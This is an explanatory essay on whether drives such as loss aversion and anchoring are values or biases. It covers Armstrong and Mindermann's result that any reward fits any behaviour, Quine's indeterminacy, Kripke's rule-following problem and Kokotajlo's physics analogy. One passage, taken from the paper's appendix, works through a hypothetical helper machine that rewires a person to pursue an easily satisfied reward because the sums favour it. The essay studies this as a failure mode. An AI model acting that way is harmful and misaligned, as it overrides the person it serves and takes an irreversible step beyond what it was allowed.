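# Whether a Human Drive Is a Value or a Bias, and How to Judge When Nothing Settles It

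## What it means to call a drive a value or a bias

People act on many tendencies that they never chose. Most people mind losing a sum of money more than they enjoy winning the same sum. Some crave a drug they wish they could leave alone. Hearing a random number can change what a shopper will pay for a bottle of wine a minute later. When economists judge whether a policy leaves people better off, they sort such tendencies into values, which express what a person cares about, and biases, which get in the way of it. Researchers in value learning do the same when they try to build machines that work out what people value from their behaviour, words or feedback and then act on it. It is unclear what, if anything, makes the sorting correct.

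The problem came up in a short exchange in 2018 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In his post *Beyond algorithmic equivalence: self-modelling*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined an agent whose price for an object drifts towards a random number it has just heard, which psychologists call anchoring. Whenever the agent knows about this effect, it blocks its future self from seeing the number. Armstrong argued that the anchoring is a bias because the agent is fighting it. More generally, one might take an agent's values to be the ones it has in its model of itself.

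A commenter pointed out that people keep revising such self-models, as a heroin-using philosopher might, and suggested that it may be "fundamentally indeterminate" whether some drives are values or biases. Armstrong agreed that this was true in principle, but said "we can make some good judgements in practice". It is odd to believe both, because if nothing makes a judgement correct, it is hard to see what makes it good.

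In this report, a drive is any stable tendency that moves a person to act or choose, whether or not it has been classed as a value or a bias. A value is something the person cares about. A bias is a systematic error in pursuing what the person cares about. It consistently leans in one direction, whereas random errors tend to cancel out.

Whether a drive is called a value or a bias matters because the label affects how a helper treats it. A helper acting on a person's behalf, whether a financial adviser or a piece of software, should promote that person's values and correct for, or at least ignore, their biases. A helper who mistakes a value for a bias overrides something the person cares about while trying to help. The opposite mistake, which is harder to notice, leads the helper to work hard at giving the person more of something they never wanted.

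### One refusal, two readings

In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) expected few people to accept a coin toss that pays $150 on heads and costs $100 on tails. Most people turn down an even-odds bet unless the possible win is at least twice the possible loss. Psychologists call the drive behind these refusals loss aversion.

Take a person who refuses, and suppose that losses count double in the choice. If they count double because the person really does care twice as much about losing a dollar as about gaining one, the gamble is worth

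0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −25

and refusing is right. If the doubling is an error, and a dollar lost matters to this person exactly as much as a dollar gained, the gamble is worth

0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = +25

and refusing is a mistake. The person says no in both cases. (The sums simplify a little. Kahneman puts the weight on losses at about 2 to 2.5, and the top of that range would push the −25 down to −50.)

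Ordinary caution about money does not explain the refusal. Economists have long modelled it by assuming that an extra dollar matters less the more money a person already has. In 1738, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the benefit of wealth grows as its logarithm. Under that formula, anyone with more than $300 should take the bet.

Kahneman's lecture contains support for both readings. Suppose we ask people to estimate their total wealth, W, and then choose between owning W and an even chance of owning W − 100 or W + 150. This is the same gamble, but in informal experiments people now mildly prefer to take it. On reflection, most also agree that the difference in wording is too slight to justify different choices. This is some evidence of error, but agreeing that the two answers should match does not settle which one should change. The wealth wording may correct a mistake, or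 it may hide a loss that the person minds. Kahneman also warns that a theory of choice that ignores the pain of losses will give advice that fails to maximise the benefit people actually experience. Economists still argue about how irrational such choices are, for example in Wakker's (2025) comment on recent experiments.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong had already worked out a notation for this kind of ambiguity with the computer scientist Sören Mindermann in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They write π for a person's policy, which is the full rule for what the person does in every situation. They then describe the person with a reward, R, which is what the person wants, and a planner, p, which turns wants into action and contains all of the person's skill and biases. Feeding the reward to the planner yields a policy, p(R). A planner-reward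 pair (p, R) is compatible with the person when p(R) = π, that is, when it reproduces everything the person does.

Two reward functions and two planners are enough to model the gamble. R₁ counts a lost dollar the same as a gained one, and R₂ counts a lost dollar double. Planner p₁ chooses whatever has the higher expected reward, and p₂ does the same after doubling every negative reward. Suppose the person who refused the 150/100 gamble accepts one with $300 to win and $100 to lose. Each cell below gives the figure the planner acts on.

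| Reward | Planner | 150/100 gamble | 300/100 gamble | Fits the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ (losses count once) | p₁ (accurate) | +25, accept | +100, accept | No |
| R₂ (losses count double) | p₁ (accurate) | −25, refuse | +50, accept | Yes |
| R₁ (losses count once) | p₂ (doubles losses) | −25, refuse | +50, accept | Yes |
| R₂ (losses count double) | p₂ (doubles losses) | −125, refuse | −50, refuse | No |

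Behaviour rules out an accurate planner with an even-handed reward, as well as doubling the losses in both the planner and the reward. But p₁(R₂) and p₂(R₁) are the same policy. They agree on every gamble of this type, so offering more gambles will never distinguish them.

There are also readings in between, in which the reward multiplies losses by a and the planner multiplies them again by b. The person's choices fix the product, ab = 2, but not a or b separately. The 150/100 gamble's true value to the person depends only on a. It is 75 − 50a, which falls from +25 when a is 1 to zero when a is 1.5 and −25 when a is 2. A helper therefore needs to know a, which the choices don't determine.

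To get that number, the helper has to add a premise, such as "people care about gains and losses equally, dollar for dollar". Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, which favour one compatible pair over another and cannot be learned from observation. They also prove that the problem is not limited to loss aversion, since any reward fits the observed behaviour when paired with some planner.

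### Unknown, hidden or absent

Someone who says that loss aversion "could be a value or a bias" may mean only that we do not know which it is. An adviser who has seen a client refuse one bet cannot tell whether the client weighs losses twice as heavily as gains or never gambles at all, but a few more offers will show which. Much uncertainty about other people is of this kind.

A stronger claim is that no amount of behaviour can reveal whether a drive is a value or a bias. This is underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits several answers, whether or not one of them is true. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences, and describes the same obstacle in both fields. A person's choices fit more than one combination of rewards, beliefs and patience unless the researcher adds restrictions,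 and the two fields add different ones.

Whether someone is biased can have an answer that their choices don't reveal. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who learns by trial and error which of several slot machines pays best. In one version, the user has a fixed perceptual bias. If, for example, this user registers only four of every five wins, they will treat a machine that pays out 50% of the time exactly as an unbiased user would treat one that pays out 40% of the time. If each of the unbiased user's machines pays out four-fifths as often as the biased user's matching machine, and both users start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, an observer who sees only their choices can do no better than guess which user is biased, however long they watch.

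Forcing a run of losses on the user does not help here, because a loss looks the same to both users. It does expose a different fault, confirmation bias, in which a user discounts bad results from a machine they already trust. A user without confirmation bias gives up on the machine, while a user with it keeps playing. Biechy and colleagues' bias distorts what the user sees rather than how much weight they give a loss, so the theorem does not decide the case of the gamble. But one of their two users is biased by construction, and the choices never reveal it.

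When behaviour can't settle whether a drive is a value or a bias, other evidence may. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls a confident opponent, Bob. Alice may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is even stronger. These exactly opposite rewards lead to the same call. Someone who could inspect the procedure in Alice's head might see whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, provided they already knew what each part of the procedure represented.

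Armstrong's *Beyond algorithmic equivalence: algorithmic noise* (2018) applies the same approach to anchoring. Anchoring is plausibly an error if the random number feeds into the part of the mind that estimates how much the person needs the wine, but it begins to look like a peculiar taste if the number feeds into the part that registers how the person feels on seeing the bottle. Armstrong conceded that this distinction still relies on a normative assumption, though perhaps a light one.

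The most radical claim, called indeterminacy, is that there is no answer to whether a drive is a value or a bias, even given all the facts about behaviour, the brain and everything else. The term has a history in the philosophy of language, where W. V. O. Quine argued that translation is indeterminate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains this thesis as the denial that there is any "fact of the matter" about which translation is right. In Quine's best-known example, the same foreign sentence can be translated as "There's a rabbit" or as "There are undetached rabbit parts". Asking the speaker which they meant doesn't help, because the reply needs translating too. A gambler's reply to "do you really care that much about losses?" may likewise be one more piece of behaviour to interpret.

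Underdetermination does not establish indeterminacy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* distinguishes the two. Quine did not think that rival theories that fit all the same observations would cast doubt on the truth of our own theory. He once argued that translation is indeterminate because theories are underdetermined, but the encyclopedia finds the argument weak, and Quine later called the more ambitious form of the thesis a conjecture.

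Armstrong's writings contain both the claim about evidence and the claim about the world. In their 2017 paper, Armstrong and Mindermann write of failing to tell "the true decomposition" from others, which presupposes that there is one. In a later post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong holds that a person's having certain preferences is an interpretation an observer adopts for some purpose, not a fact about the world. The paper's proofs support the claim about evidence, but the claim about the world needs a further argument.

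### Every drive, or only some

Indeterminacy can also be global or local. Global indeterminacy covers everything a person might care about. Armstrong begins *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* by claiming that, without strong assumptions about their rationality, neither humans nor any other agents have values. Local indeterminacy, which the commenter raised as a possibility in 2018, means that some drives are neither definitely values nor definitely biases, while others are clear. The word "tall" is similar, since some people are tall, others are not, and no measurement will settle the question for a few in the middle.

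The obvious objection to the global version is that it denies things people are sure of. A commenter under *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* said they preferred a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who thought otherwise was wrong about the world. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us, but that this was not a big problem, because we have preferences "in a subjective sense", through our empathy and self-reflection. Even if that reply fails, the objection does not apply to the local version, because a person can be sure they don't want a life of agony and still have no answer about a lost hundred dollars.

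If the global version holds, it holds for every drive alike, so it cannot explain why nearly everyone sees anchoring as an error while experts disagree about loss aversion. Armstrong's explanation is that people interpret one another using much the same assumptions. Given those assumptions, most drives are clearly either values or biases, and a few remain in dispute. This is probably the best way to make sense of the 2018 reply. "In principle" refers to every drive, considered without any assumptions, and the "good judgements in practice" are the ones people reach with the assumptions they share.

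These distinctions lead to four positions. The first is that there is no fact of the matter, because everything true of a person fits many different pairs of planner and reward and gives no reason to prefer one. The second is that there is reason to believe the pair that best explains the person, much as there is reason to believe the best theory in physics over contrived rivals that fit the same data. The third is that a drive is a bias if the person would disown it after informed and careful thought. The fourth, which Armstrong holds, is that people can judge these cases well or badly even when no underlying fact makes the judgement true.

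## The case that there is no fact of the matter

Armstrong's argument in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* starts from a simple agent called H in a world with three buttons. H can press B0 and B1, but only an outsider can press X. Its entire program is to start by pressing B0 every turn, switch between B0 and B1 whenever someone presses X, and shut off after a large number of turns.

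Armstrong offers three possible accounts of what H wants. H may want B0 pressed as often as possible, in which case X is like coercive brain surgery, because it makes H act against its own wishes. H may instead want B1 pressed, in which case X is more like letting H off some annoying social obligations. Or X may change what H enjoys, so that H always wants to press the button it is pressing.

Suppose H runs for ten turns and someone presses X once, after the fourth. H then presses B0 four times and B1 six times. If H earns a point each time it presses the button it wants, the three answers imply different scores for H and different ways to help it.

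| What H wants | What X does to H | Points out of ten | How to help H |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | Overrides it | 4 | Keep people away from X |
| B1 | Frees it | 6 | Press X at the start |
| Whichever button X has selected | Changes its tastes | 10 | Leave it alone |

Reading H's program again will not show which row is correct, because the program is the same in all three.

Some readers found the example too simple. One asked what a retractable pen wants, given that it leaves marks on paper until somebody clicks it. The reply was that many human values, especially those people have not examined much, behave like H and change with considerations that may or may not matter. Armstrong's chess program, from the same discussion, is a better example. It avoids losing its bishops, either because it is trying to keep them or because it is trying to win and faulty code makes it overrate them. The program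 compares the likely results of its moves before it picks one, so it might want something, but which of the two it wants is still ambiguous.

Drugs, propaganda or surgery can change what people do. In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann model a machine that can rewire a person to pursue a new reward. On one reading, the rewired person is as rational as before and simply wants something else, so the machine has done no harm. Even if this reading is unlikely, it can determine what the machine does, because the machine chooses the new reward and can pick one that is very easy to satisfy. Suppose the person would achieve 10 units of what they want if left alone, but 1,000 units of the new reward and 9 of the old if rewired. If the machine gives the harmless reading a probability of only 1%, the expected value of rewiring is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 9 = 18.91. That is more than the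 10 from leaving the person alone, so the machine rewires them.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

The main part of the paper assumes that the observer already knows the person's policy, π, and how the world responds to each action, so the observer would learn nothing by watching for longer. A reward gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π.

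Their proof is, as they say, trivial. It relies on a planner that ignores whatever reward it receives and always outputs π. For example, we can say that the loss-averse gambler wants only to go broke, provided we add that their planner ignores this wish and always refuses the 150/100 bet and accepts the 300/100 bet. The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π will produce it from some reward. Behaviour can therefore rule out planners that could never have produced it, but it cannot rule out any reward.

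Nobody would take the planner that ignores its reward seriously. But rejecting it requires an opinion about planners, and the observer did not get that opinion from watching π. The same gambler shows how much work such opinions do. The accurate planner p₁ fits the choices when paired with R₂, which counts losses double, and p₂, which doubles losses itself, fits them when paired with the even-handed R₁. If the observer starts out thinking the two rewards equally likely, and thinks that a person's reward has no bearing on which planner they have, then Bayes' rule gives

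P(R₂ | choices) = P(p₁).

The probability that the person really cares twice as much about losses equals the probability the observer gave to an accurate planner before seeing any choices. An observer who was 90% sure that people choose accurately ends up 90% sure that loss aversion is a value, while one who was 10% sure ends up, on the same evidence, 90% sure that it is a bias.

In easier cases, weak assumptions can be enough to infer what someone prefers. A commenter under Armstrong's post imagined a toddler who can reach a cupcake and a cricket. At first the child eats the cricket and cries. By the fiftieth time, the child reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. Anyone who assumes that people drift towards what they prefer as they learn can conclude that the child prefers cupcakes. Without that assumption, the child might prefer crickets and be getting better at avoiding them.

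Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. They treat behaviour as the "is" and reward as the "ought". The comparison is loose, because what a person wants looks like a fact about that person, which someone could report without holding any view about what ought to happen. Treating wants as an "ought" from the start assumes part of what the argument is meant to establish.

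How much could a helper lose by guessing the reward wrongly? Write V(π, R) for the total reward that policy π can expect to collect when the true reward is R, and V*(R) for the most that any policy could collect. The regret of a policy is its shortfall:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy π the helper follows,

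max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Whatever policy the helper follows, some reward makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. The better a policy does for a reward R, the worse it does for −R, so its two regrets add up to the full distance between the best and worst outcomes under R. At least one of them must therefore be half that distance or more. For example, a helper has to pick one of two boxes for someone, knowing that the person values one at +1 and the other at −1 but not which is which. Always picking the left box risks a regret of 2, the worst possible. Tossing a coin gives an expected value of 0 and a regret of 1, and no method guarantees less. A helper may do better than this worst case, but it can't guarantee doing much better if it refuses to rule out any rewards.

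### Why preferring the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit their data, and they usually solve it by preferring the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not work for planners and rewards. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of something. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because the tosses can't be described more briefly than by listing them.

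They then construct three "degenerate" pairs, each of which fits the person perfectly and is useless as an account of what the person wants.

The first is (p_π, 0). The reward is zero for everything, and the planner p_π turns every reward into π, so p_π(0) = π. On this account, the gambler is an automaton who wants nothing.

In the second, (p_g, R_π), the planner is greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward R_π gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The planner therefore always chooses the action the person takes, so p_g(R_π) = π. This gambler wants to refuse the first bet and accept the second, and never makes a mistake.

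The third pair, (−p_g, −R_π), negates both parts of the second. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p_g picks the action with the lowest reward. The two minus signs cancel, so −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π. Under this pair, the gambler always does what they least want to do.

All three are easy to write down once you have π. Any description of a planner and reward that fits the person already contains π, because running the planner on the reward produces it. A few extra lines of code can therefore turn any account of the person, however sensible, into a degenerate one.

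The number of extra lines depends on the programming language, and someone could rig a language so that the sensible pair is written "0" and everything else takes pages. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann consider four conversions. Three turn a pair (p, R) into the three degenerate pairs for the same policy, and the fourth turns it into its negative, (−p, −R). A language is c-reasonable if none of these conversions adds more than c to a pair's complexity. In ordinary languages c should be small, since finding the highest-scoring action takes a short loop and reversing a reward takes a minus sign.

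The proof is then short. Let (p, R) be the simplest of all the pairs that fit the person, and let K stand for complexity. In a c-reasonable language,

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

and the same holds for the other two degenerate pairs. If the simplest pair takes a million bits to describe and c is 200, no degenerate pair takes more than 1,000,200. The same reasoning shows that (p, R) and (−p, −R) are never more than c apart, because a second reversal restores the original. An observer who goes by simplicity cannot tell a person who pursues their goals with ordinary human clumsiness from one who has the opposite goals and an equally elaborate talent for defeating them.

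This last step has a small gap. Under a strict simplicity rule, each additional bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a ten-bit difference would make one pair about a thousand times likelier than its negative. But the proof doesn't establish which of the two is shorter, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be the sensible one. The difference in length would also come from minus signs, which are an odd basis for deciding whether somebody enjoys their life.

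Changing the measure of simplicity does not seem to help either. Counting running time as well as length would penalize the greedy planner, which consults π once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a planner with a suitable shortcut avoids the extra computation. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone still allows the pair with zero reward, and limiting that of the planner alone allows the two greedy pairs. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a combination that uses the zero-reward pair in half of all situations and a greedy pair in the rest would still meet the requirement.

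The argument so far shows that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. Simplicity counts against the sensible pair only if that pair is noticeably more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is, but they state this as a conjecture and argue for it informally. They say a proof would need a precise definition of a "reasonable" pair, which would probably solve the whole problem.

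Some of their reasons are better than others. A reasonable pair of planner and reward has to specify how large every bias is in every situation, including why irrelevant numbers seem to distort the price of chocolate more than the price of wine. The automaton and the flawless gambler need none of this large body of information. They also point out that people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people change their minds about their own rationality, as in an experiment by Slovic and Tversky. A particular division into planner and reward would therefore partly reflect whoever made it, as well as the person it describes. Finally, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years without finding one.

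The evidence of disagreement shows only that human judgements about rationality are complicated. This supports the conjecture as Armstrong and Mindermann state it, because they define "reasonable" as agreeing with those judgements. But people can disagree in complicated ways about a question with a simple answer, so someone who thinks that a person's true goals might differ from what we would judge them to be has little reason to accept that those goals are complex. Daniel Kokotajlo has raised a broader objection, that similar reasoning would also discredit simplicity in physics. This objection is central to the view that the best explanation of a person settles the matter.

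### From no evidence to no fact

None of this yet shows that there is no fact about what a person wants. A commenter under Armstrong's post complained that he seemed to argue from "we cannot prove it" to "it is neither true nor false", which is invalid. The distinction matters in practice, although another commenter replied that it makes no practical difference whether people lack values or have values that nobody can ever discover. If there is an answer, a new kind of evidence, such as a better understanding of the brain, might reveal it, and if there is none, looking for it is a waste of time.

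Armstrong illustrates the difference in *Learning values, or defining them?* with two questions that nobody can fully resolve. The first is whether a teapot is floating somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars. We have not searched, and a teapot there today could fall into the sun before we did. Still, we think the question has an answer, because a probe sent to the right place would have found either the teapot or nothing. The second question is who won the football match between Argentina and England at the 1986 World Cup. The referee allowed a goal that Diego Maradona had scored with his hand, and Argentina went through. We already know every relevant fact about the match, and the answer still depends on whether "winning" means getting the official result or getting it within the rules.

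Researchers in value learning usually assume that a person has a true reward R and then present a procedure P for estimating it. Armstrong thinks that in most cases they have only proposed P as a definition of human values. He says the difference matters. Someone who believes in a true R and finds a fault in P will try to bring P closer to R, even though nobody has said what R is, whereas someone who sees P as a definition will ask whether it is a good one. Similarly, if we define the winner of a football match as whoever the official result favours, we have to decide whether we can accept results in which the referee missed a handball.

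This is sensible advice about research, but Armstrong recommends it even to people who believe in a true reward, so it is a weak argument that there isn't one. The analogy shows what it would be like for values to have no fact behind them, but not that they are more like the match than the teapot. Another reader objected that the match has an ordinary answer, which anyone can look up. The objection is partly right, since most people who ask who won want the official result. The question is open only for someone who thinks that the official result and the rules both help determine what "won" means.

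In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong gives a more direct example. When pollsters asked Americans during the Cold War whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% agreed. Of the same group, 66% then agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. When the pollsters reversed the order, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones. So support for the communist journalists about doubled when people had just claimed the same freedom for their own side. Armstrong thinks that some respondents had firm views about press freedom or national security, but that most had weak versions of both, and whichever question came first brought one of them to the front. To ask which were their real values is, he says, the wrong question. (His word for such values is "underdetermined",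 but what he describes is indeterminacy.)

The figures do show that many people had no settled answer ready, but they may still have had a value that would have settled it. Perhaps they cared about treating both sides alike and did not think of it until the second question made the comparison obvious. In that case the 36% partly reflected an oversight that most respondents would have corrected after a moment's thought. To show that the question had no right answer, Armstrong would need to find people who think it through carefully and still reach different answers depending on how they started.

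### Translation and rule-following

Philosophers of language have tried to make the same move from evidence to fact. Quine's thesis in *Word and Object*, quoted in Pagin (1995), is that manuals for translating a language can be "all compatible with the totality of speech dispositions, yet incompatible with one another". By itself this is a claim about evidence. Quine gets from it to a claim about fact with a premise in the late book *Pursuit of Truth*, that dispositions to observable behaviour are "all there is for semantics to be right or wrong about". If meaning consists only of such dispositions, there is no fact of the matter about anything they leave undecided.

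Quine's account of translation makes this less strange than it sounds. A linguist among speakers of an unknown language guesses at a few sentences, tries them out, watches for puzzled faces and revises. The linguist would rather not attribute absurd beliefs to the speakers or an absurdly complicated grammar to their language, but no rule says how much of one to accept to avoid the other. The translator assigns beliefs and meanings much as an observer assigns planners and rewards, since an odd remark may express a normal thought in unfamiliar words or an odd thought in familiar ones. For Quine, if a manual keeps the conversation flowing, there is nothing further for it to get right. He speaks of better and worse manuals, and thinks that the translator is bound to "impose about as much as he discovers". Armstrong's view that a procedure defines a person's values is very close to this.

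Quine also discusses a close relative of the pair (−p, −R). The philosopher Gerald Massey constructed a translation manual that swaps "and" with "or" and "all" with "some", and treats every sentence a speaker volunteers as something the speaker is denying. Someone who says "it is raining" is translated as denying that it isn't raining. The manual conflicts with the ordinary one on every sentence but fits behaviour just as well. Quine was not very impressed, because the manual depends on a "gratuitous reversal" of how translators normally take what people say. He preferred an example by Edwin Levy that relied on unusual geometries. Since the most famous defender of indeterminacy did not want to rest his case on a complete reversal, the case about values probably should not rest on one either.

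Quine's premise is also harder to accept for values than for public language. For values, the premise would be that only a person's behaviour can make claims about their wants right or wrong. Armstrong does not believe this, since he would also look at how the brain produces a choice, as in the cases of anchoring and Alice at the poker table.

The argument could use a broader premise, based on all the physical facts. A. W. Moore's *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* restates Quine's distinction in these terms. If two rival accounts fit all possible evidence but only one fits the physical facts, the choice between them is merely underdetermined. If both fit every physical fact, it is indeterminate. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems don't by themselves establish indeterminacy in this sense. They show that many pairs share a policy, but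 a policy leaves out most of the facts about a person. Two people with the same policy may have quite different brains, as the two versions of Alice do. H meets the standard, since there are no facts about it beyond its program, but H, unlike a person, hardly seems to want anything.

Moore also asks how we could tell that we had reached a case of indeterminacy. How do we know, for instance, that two biological theories differ over a fact while two translation manuals do not? Physics or neuroscience might turn out to bear on meaning. Moore argues that any answer will bring back a distinction Quine rejected, between sentences that are true because of what their words mean and sentences that are true because of how the world is. The same would apply to values. To be sure that no discovery about the brain could show loss aversion to be a bias, we would have to know this from what the word "bias"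 means.

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) goes further than Quine, because it allows facts beyond behaviour. Verheggen sets out the problem in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you now work out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" you always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so you should have answered 5. All your earlier calculations fit both functions. The sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

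Guardo's *Two Epistemological Arguments against Two Semantic Dispositionalisms* lists three arguments that Kripke gives against the view that you meant plus because you are disposed to give sums as answers. First, some numbers are too large for anyone to add, so people have no disposition to give their sum. Second, meaning addition commits a person to a certain answer, while a disposition only determines which answer they will in fact give. Third, people are disposed to make mistakes.

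The argument from mistakes has the same structure as the problem of telling values from biases. A child who never carries will answer 115 to 68 + 57. The child may be adding badly, or correctly performing a different operation that involves no carrying. Anyone who defines what the child means by what the child is disposed to answer must choose the second interpretation, and by the same definition nobody ever makes a systematic mistake. Choosing the first requires already knowing that the child means addition. In terms of p(R) = π, the operation corresponds to the reward R, the habit of not carrying to the planner p, and the child's answers to the policy π.

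Kripke's sceptic claims that even God, looking into your mind, would not find the fact that you meant plus, so searching your own memory and feelings would not reveal it either. The plan to settle questions about values by inspecting the brain works only if we know what the brain's parts represent. If the sceptic is right, we could not learn that from anything inside Alice's head.

But this argument applies to far more than values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes it as a challenge to the idea that there are facts about the meanings of words and the contents of thoughts. Someone who accepts it has to say that there is no fact about whether the gambler truly minds losing money, and also none about whether anyone has ever added two numbers. Most people would take that as a reason to think the argument is flawed. Even those who accept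 it learn nothing specific to loss aversion, since the same conclusion applies equally to arithmetic.

### What it would take for only some drives to be indeterminate

The theorems have the same difficulty. A man touches a hot stove and snatches his hand away. By Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, his behaviour fits a reward on which he loves being burned and a planner that makes him avoid whatever he loves. The same proof applies to the gambler. If it makes the gambler's loss aversion indeterminate, it also makes the man's dislike of burns indeterminate. If we may dismiss the proof for burns, we need a further reason to accept it for loss aversion. The claim in the 2018 exchange under *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* was that *some* drives might be neither values nor biases, and a theorem that applies equally to every drive can't be used to identify which ones.

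One way to make precise the claim that there is no fact of the matter about some drives is to start with all the planner-reward pairs that fit a person and remove those that break some further constraint, such as that people do not love being burned. The remaining pairs are the admissible pairs. A drive is definitely a value if every admissible pair puts it in the reward, and definitely a bias if every admissible pair puts it in the planner. It is indeterminate if some admissible pairs put it in the reward and others put it in the planner, and this would remain true however much we learned about the person.

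Without constraints, every pair is admissible and every drive is indeterminate, which is Armstrong's starting point. Very strict constraints would leave only one pair and make nothing indeterminate, so the claim that only some drives are indeterminate needs constraints somewhere in between. One modest constraint is that hearing a number does not change what a bottle of wine is worth to someone. For the person whose price for wine follows a random number, this removes every pair in which anchoring is a taste. The gambler's reward multiplies losses by a and the planner multiplies them again by b, with ab = 2. The constraint does not restrict a, which may still be anywhere from 1 to 2, so the gambler's case remains indeterminate.

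Other constraints would narrow the choice of a and b. If we assume that people care only about how much money they end up with, and that a dollar more or less matters equally to them, we must set a to 1 and call the doubling a bias. We must instead set b to 1 and call it a value if we assume that adults choose accurately when the stakes are clear. Loss aversion is indeterminate only if neither of these constraints, nor any other that would decide between them, is binding. The football match is a useful model of this kind of indeterminacy. We can say with some confidence that no fact settles who properly won it, because we have the film, the referee's decision and the rulebook, and we can name the two standards that conflict.

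Nobody has yet done as much for loss aversion. We can name two standards, what people choose and what they would choose after thinking it over, and each has some claim to show what they care about. But we seem to lack some of the relevant facts. We know little about how the brain produces the refusal, or what most people would say after considering the bet carefully from several angles. Until we know more, we can't tell whether the gambler's case resembles the match or the teapot.

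## The case that the best explanation of a person settles the question

Realists about wants think the gambler's case resembles the teapot. They hold that a want is a real part of someone's mind, as is the blind spot or bad habit that gets in its way, and that we find out about both by looking for the best overall explanation of the person. Nobody can see a want directly, but physicists believe in electrons, which are also impossible to see directly, because theories with them explain far more than theories without them.

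A man pats his coat pockets, then his trouser pockets, and then walks back to his car. He probably wants his keys and has forgotten where he left them. That one want and one lapse of memory explain everything he has done. They also explain why he would stop as soon as he saw the keys in the car door, and why he would have skipped the patting if a passer-by had pointed to them. Someone could claim instead that he wants to pat pockets and walk to cars, which fits what he has done so far but doesn't explain why he would stop or skip the patting.

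Armstrong and Mindermann could answer that a complete policy already includes what the man does when a passer-by points, so a reward tailored to the policy will predict that correctly too. This is true, but such a reward only lists what he does in each case. It doesn't explain the pattern, which gives a realist good reason to disbelieve it.

### The parallel with physics

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster with a background in philosophy, used an analogy with physics to challenge Armstrong and Mindermann's argument in an exchange on LessWrong. Physicists try to explain the sequence of all events, E, with initial conditions, C, and laws, L, that turn C into E. So L(C) = E, which has the same form as p(R) = π and allows the same kinds of cheating.

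| | A person | The universe |
|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining | The policy π | The events E |
| Sensible account | Planner p and reward R | Laws L and initial conditions C |
| Cheat that empties one half | A planner that always outputs π, and a reward of zero | A law that E happens, and an initial void |
| Cheat that copies the answer into the other half | A greedy planner, and a reward for doing whatever π does | Laws that do nothing, and initial conditions that already contain E |

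The cheats in the right-hand column are only a few lines longer than the sensible account of the universe, because they can include that account and run it to produce E. They would also be dangerous to believe. For example, under the law that E happens, changing the initial conditions makes no difference, so posting the nuclear launch codes on the internet would have been harmless.

Hardly anyone concludes that simplicity is useless in physics. Kokotajlo therefore questioned the argument about people, specifically its claim that the sensible pair is noticeably more complex than the simplest one. He called the opposite claim the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, which says that the sensible pair is the simplest way to generate the person's policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems are consistent with this hypothesis. Every degenerate pair has to contain π, and the shortest way to write π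 may be p(R), where p and R are the sensible pair. If so, a search through programs from shortest to longest would find the sensible pair first and the degenerate pairs slightly later.

Kokotajlo also thought that Armstrong and Mindermann's informal reasons for calling the sensible pair complex were weak. A full account of human biases would be long, but so would any account of human behavior, so the question is which is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had added that the sensible pair contains information that the policy lacks, such as which actions are mistakes. Kokotajlo replied that this is true of any way of generating anything. The phrase "a thousand nines" contains the spelling of "thousand", which the digits don't, but it is still much shorter than they are. He also argued that if thousands of years of failure by philosophers and economists count against a simple account of people,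 the unfinished state of physics should count against simple physical laws.

These are good objections to the paper, though Kokotajlo did not believe the hypothesis either. He doubted it partly because a very short program might generate a whole universe in which somebody writes out a person's policy in flaming letters. The simplest explanation of that person could then be to copy down the letters.

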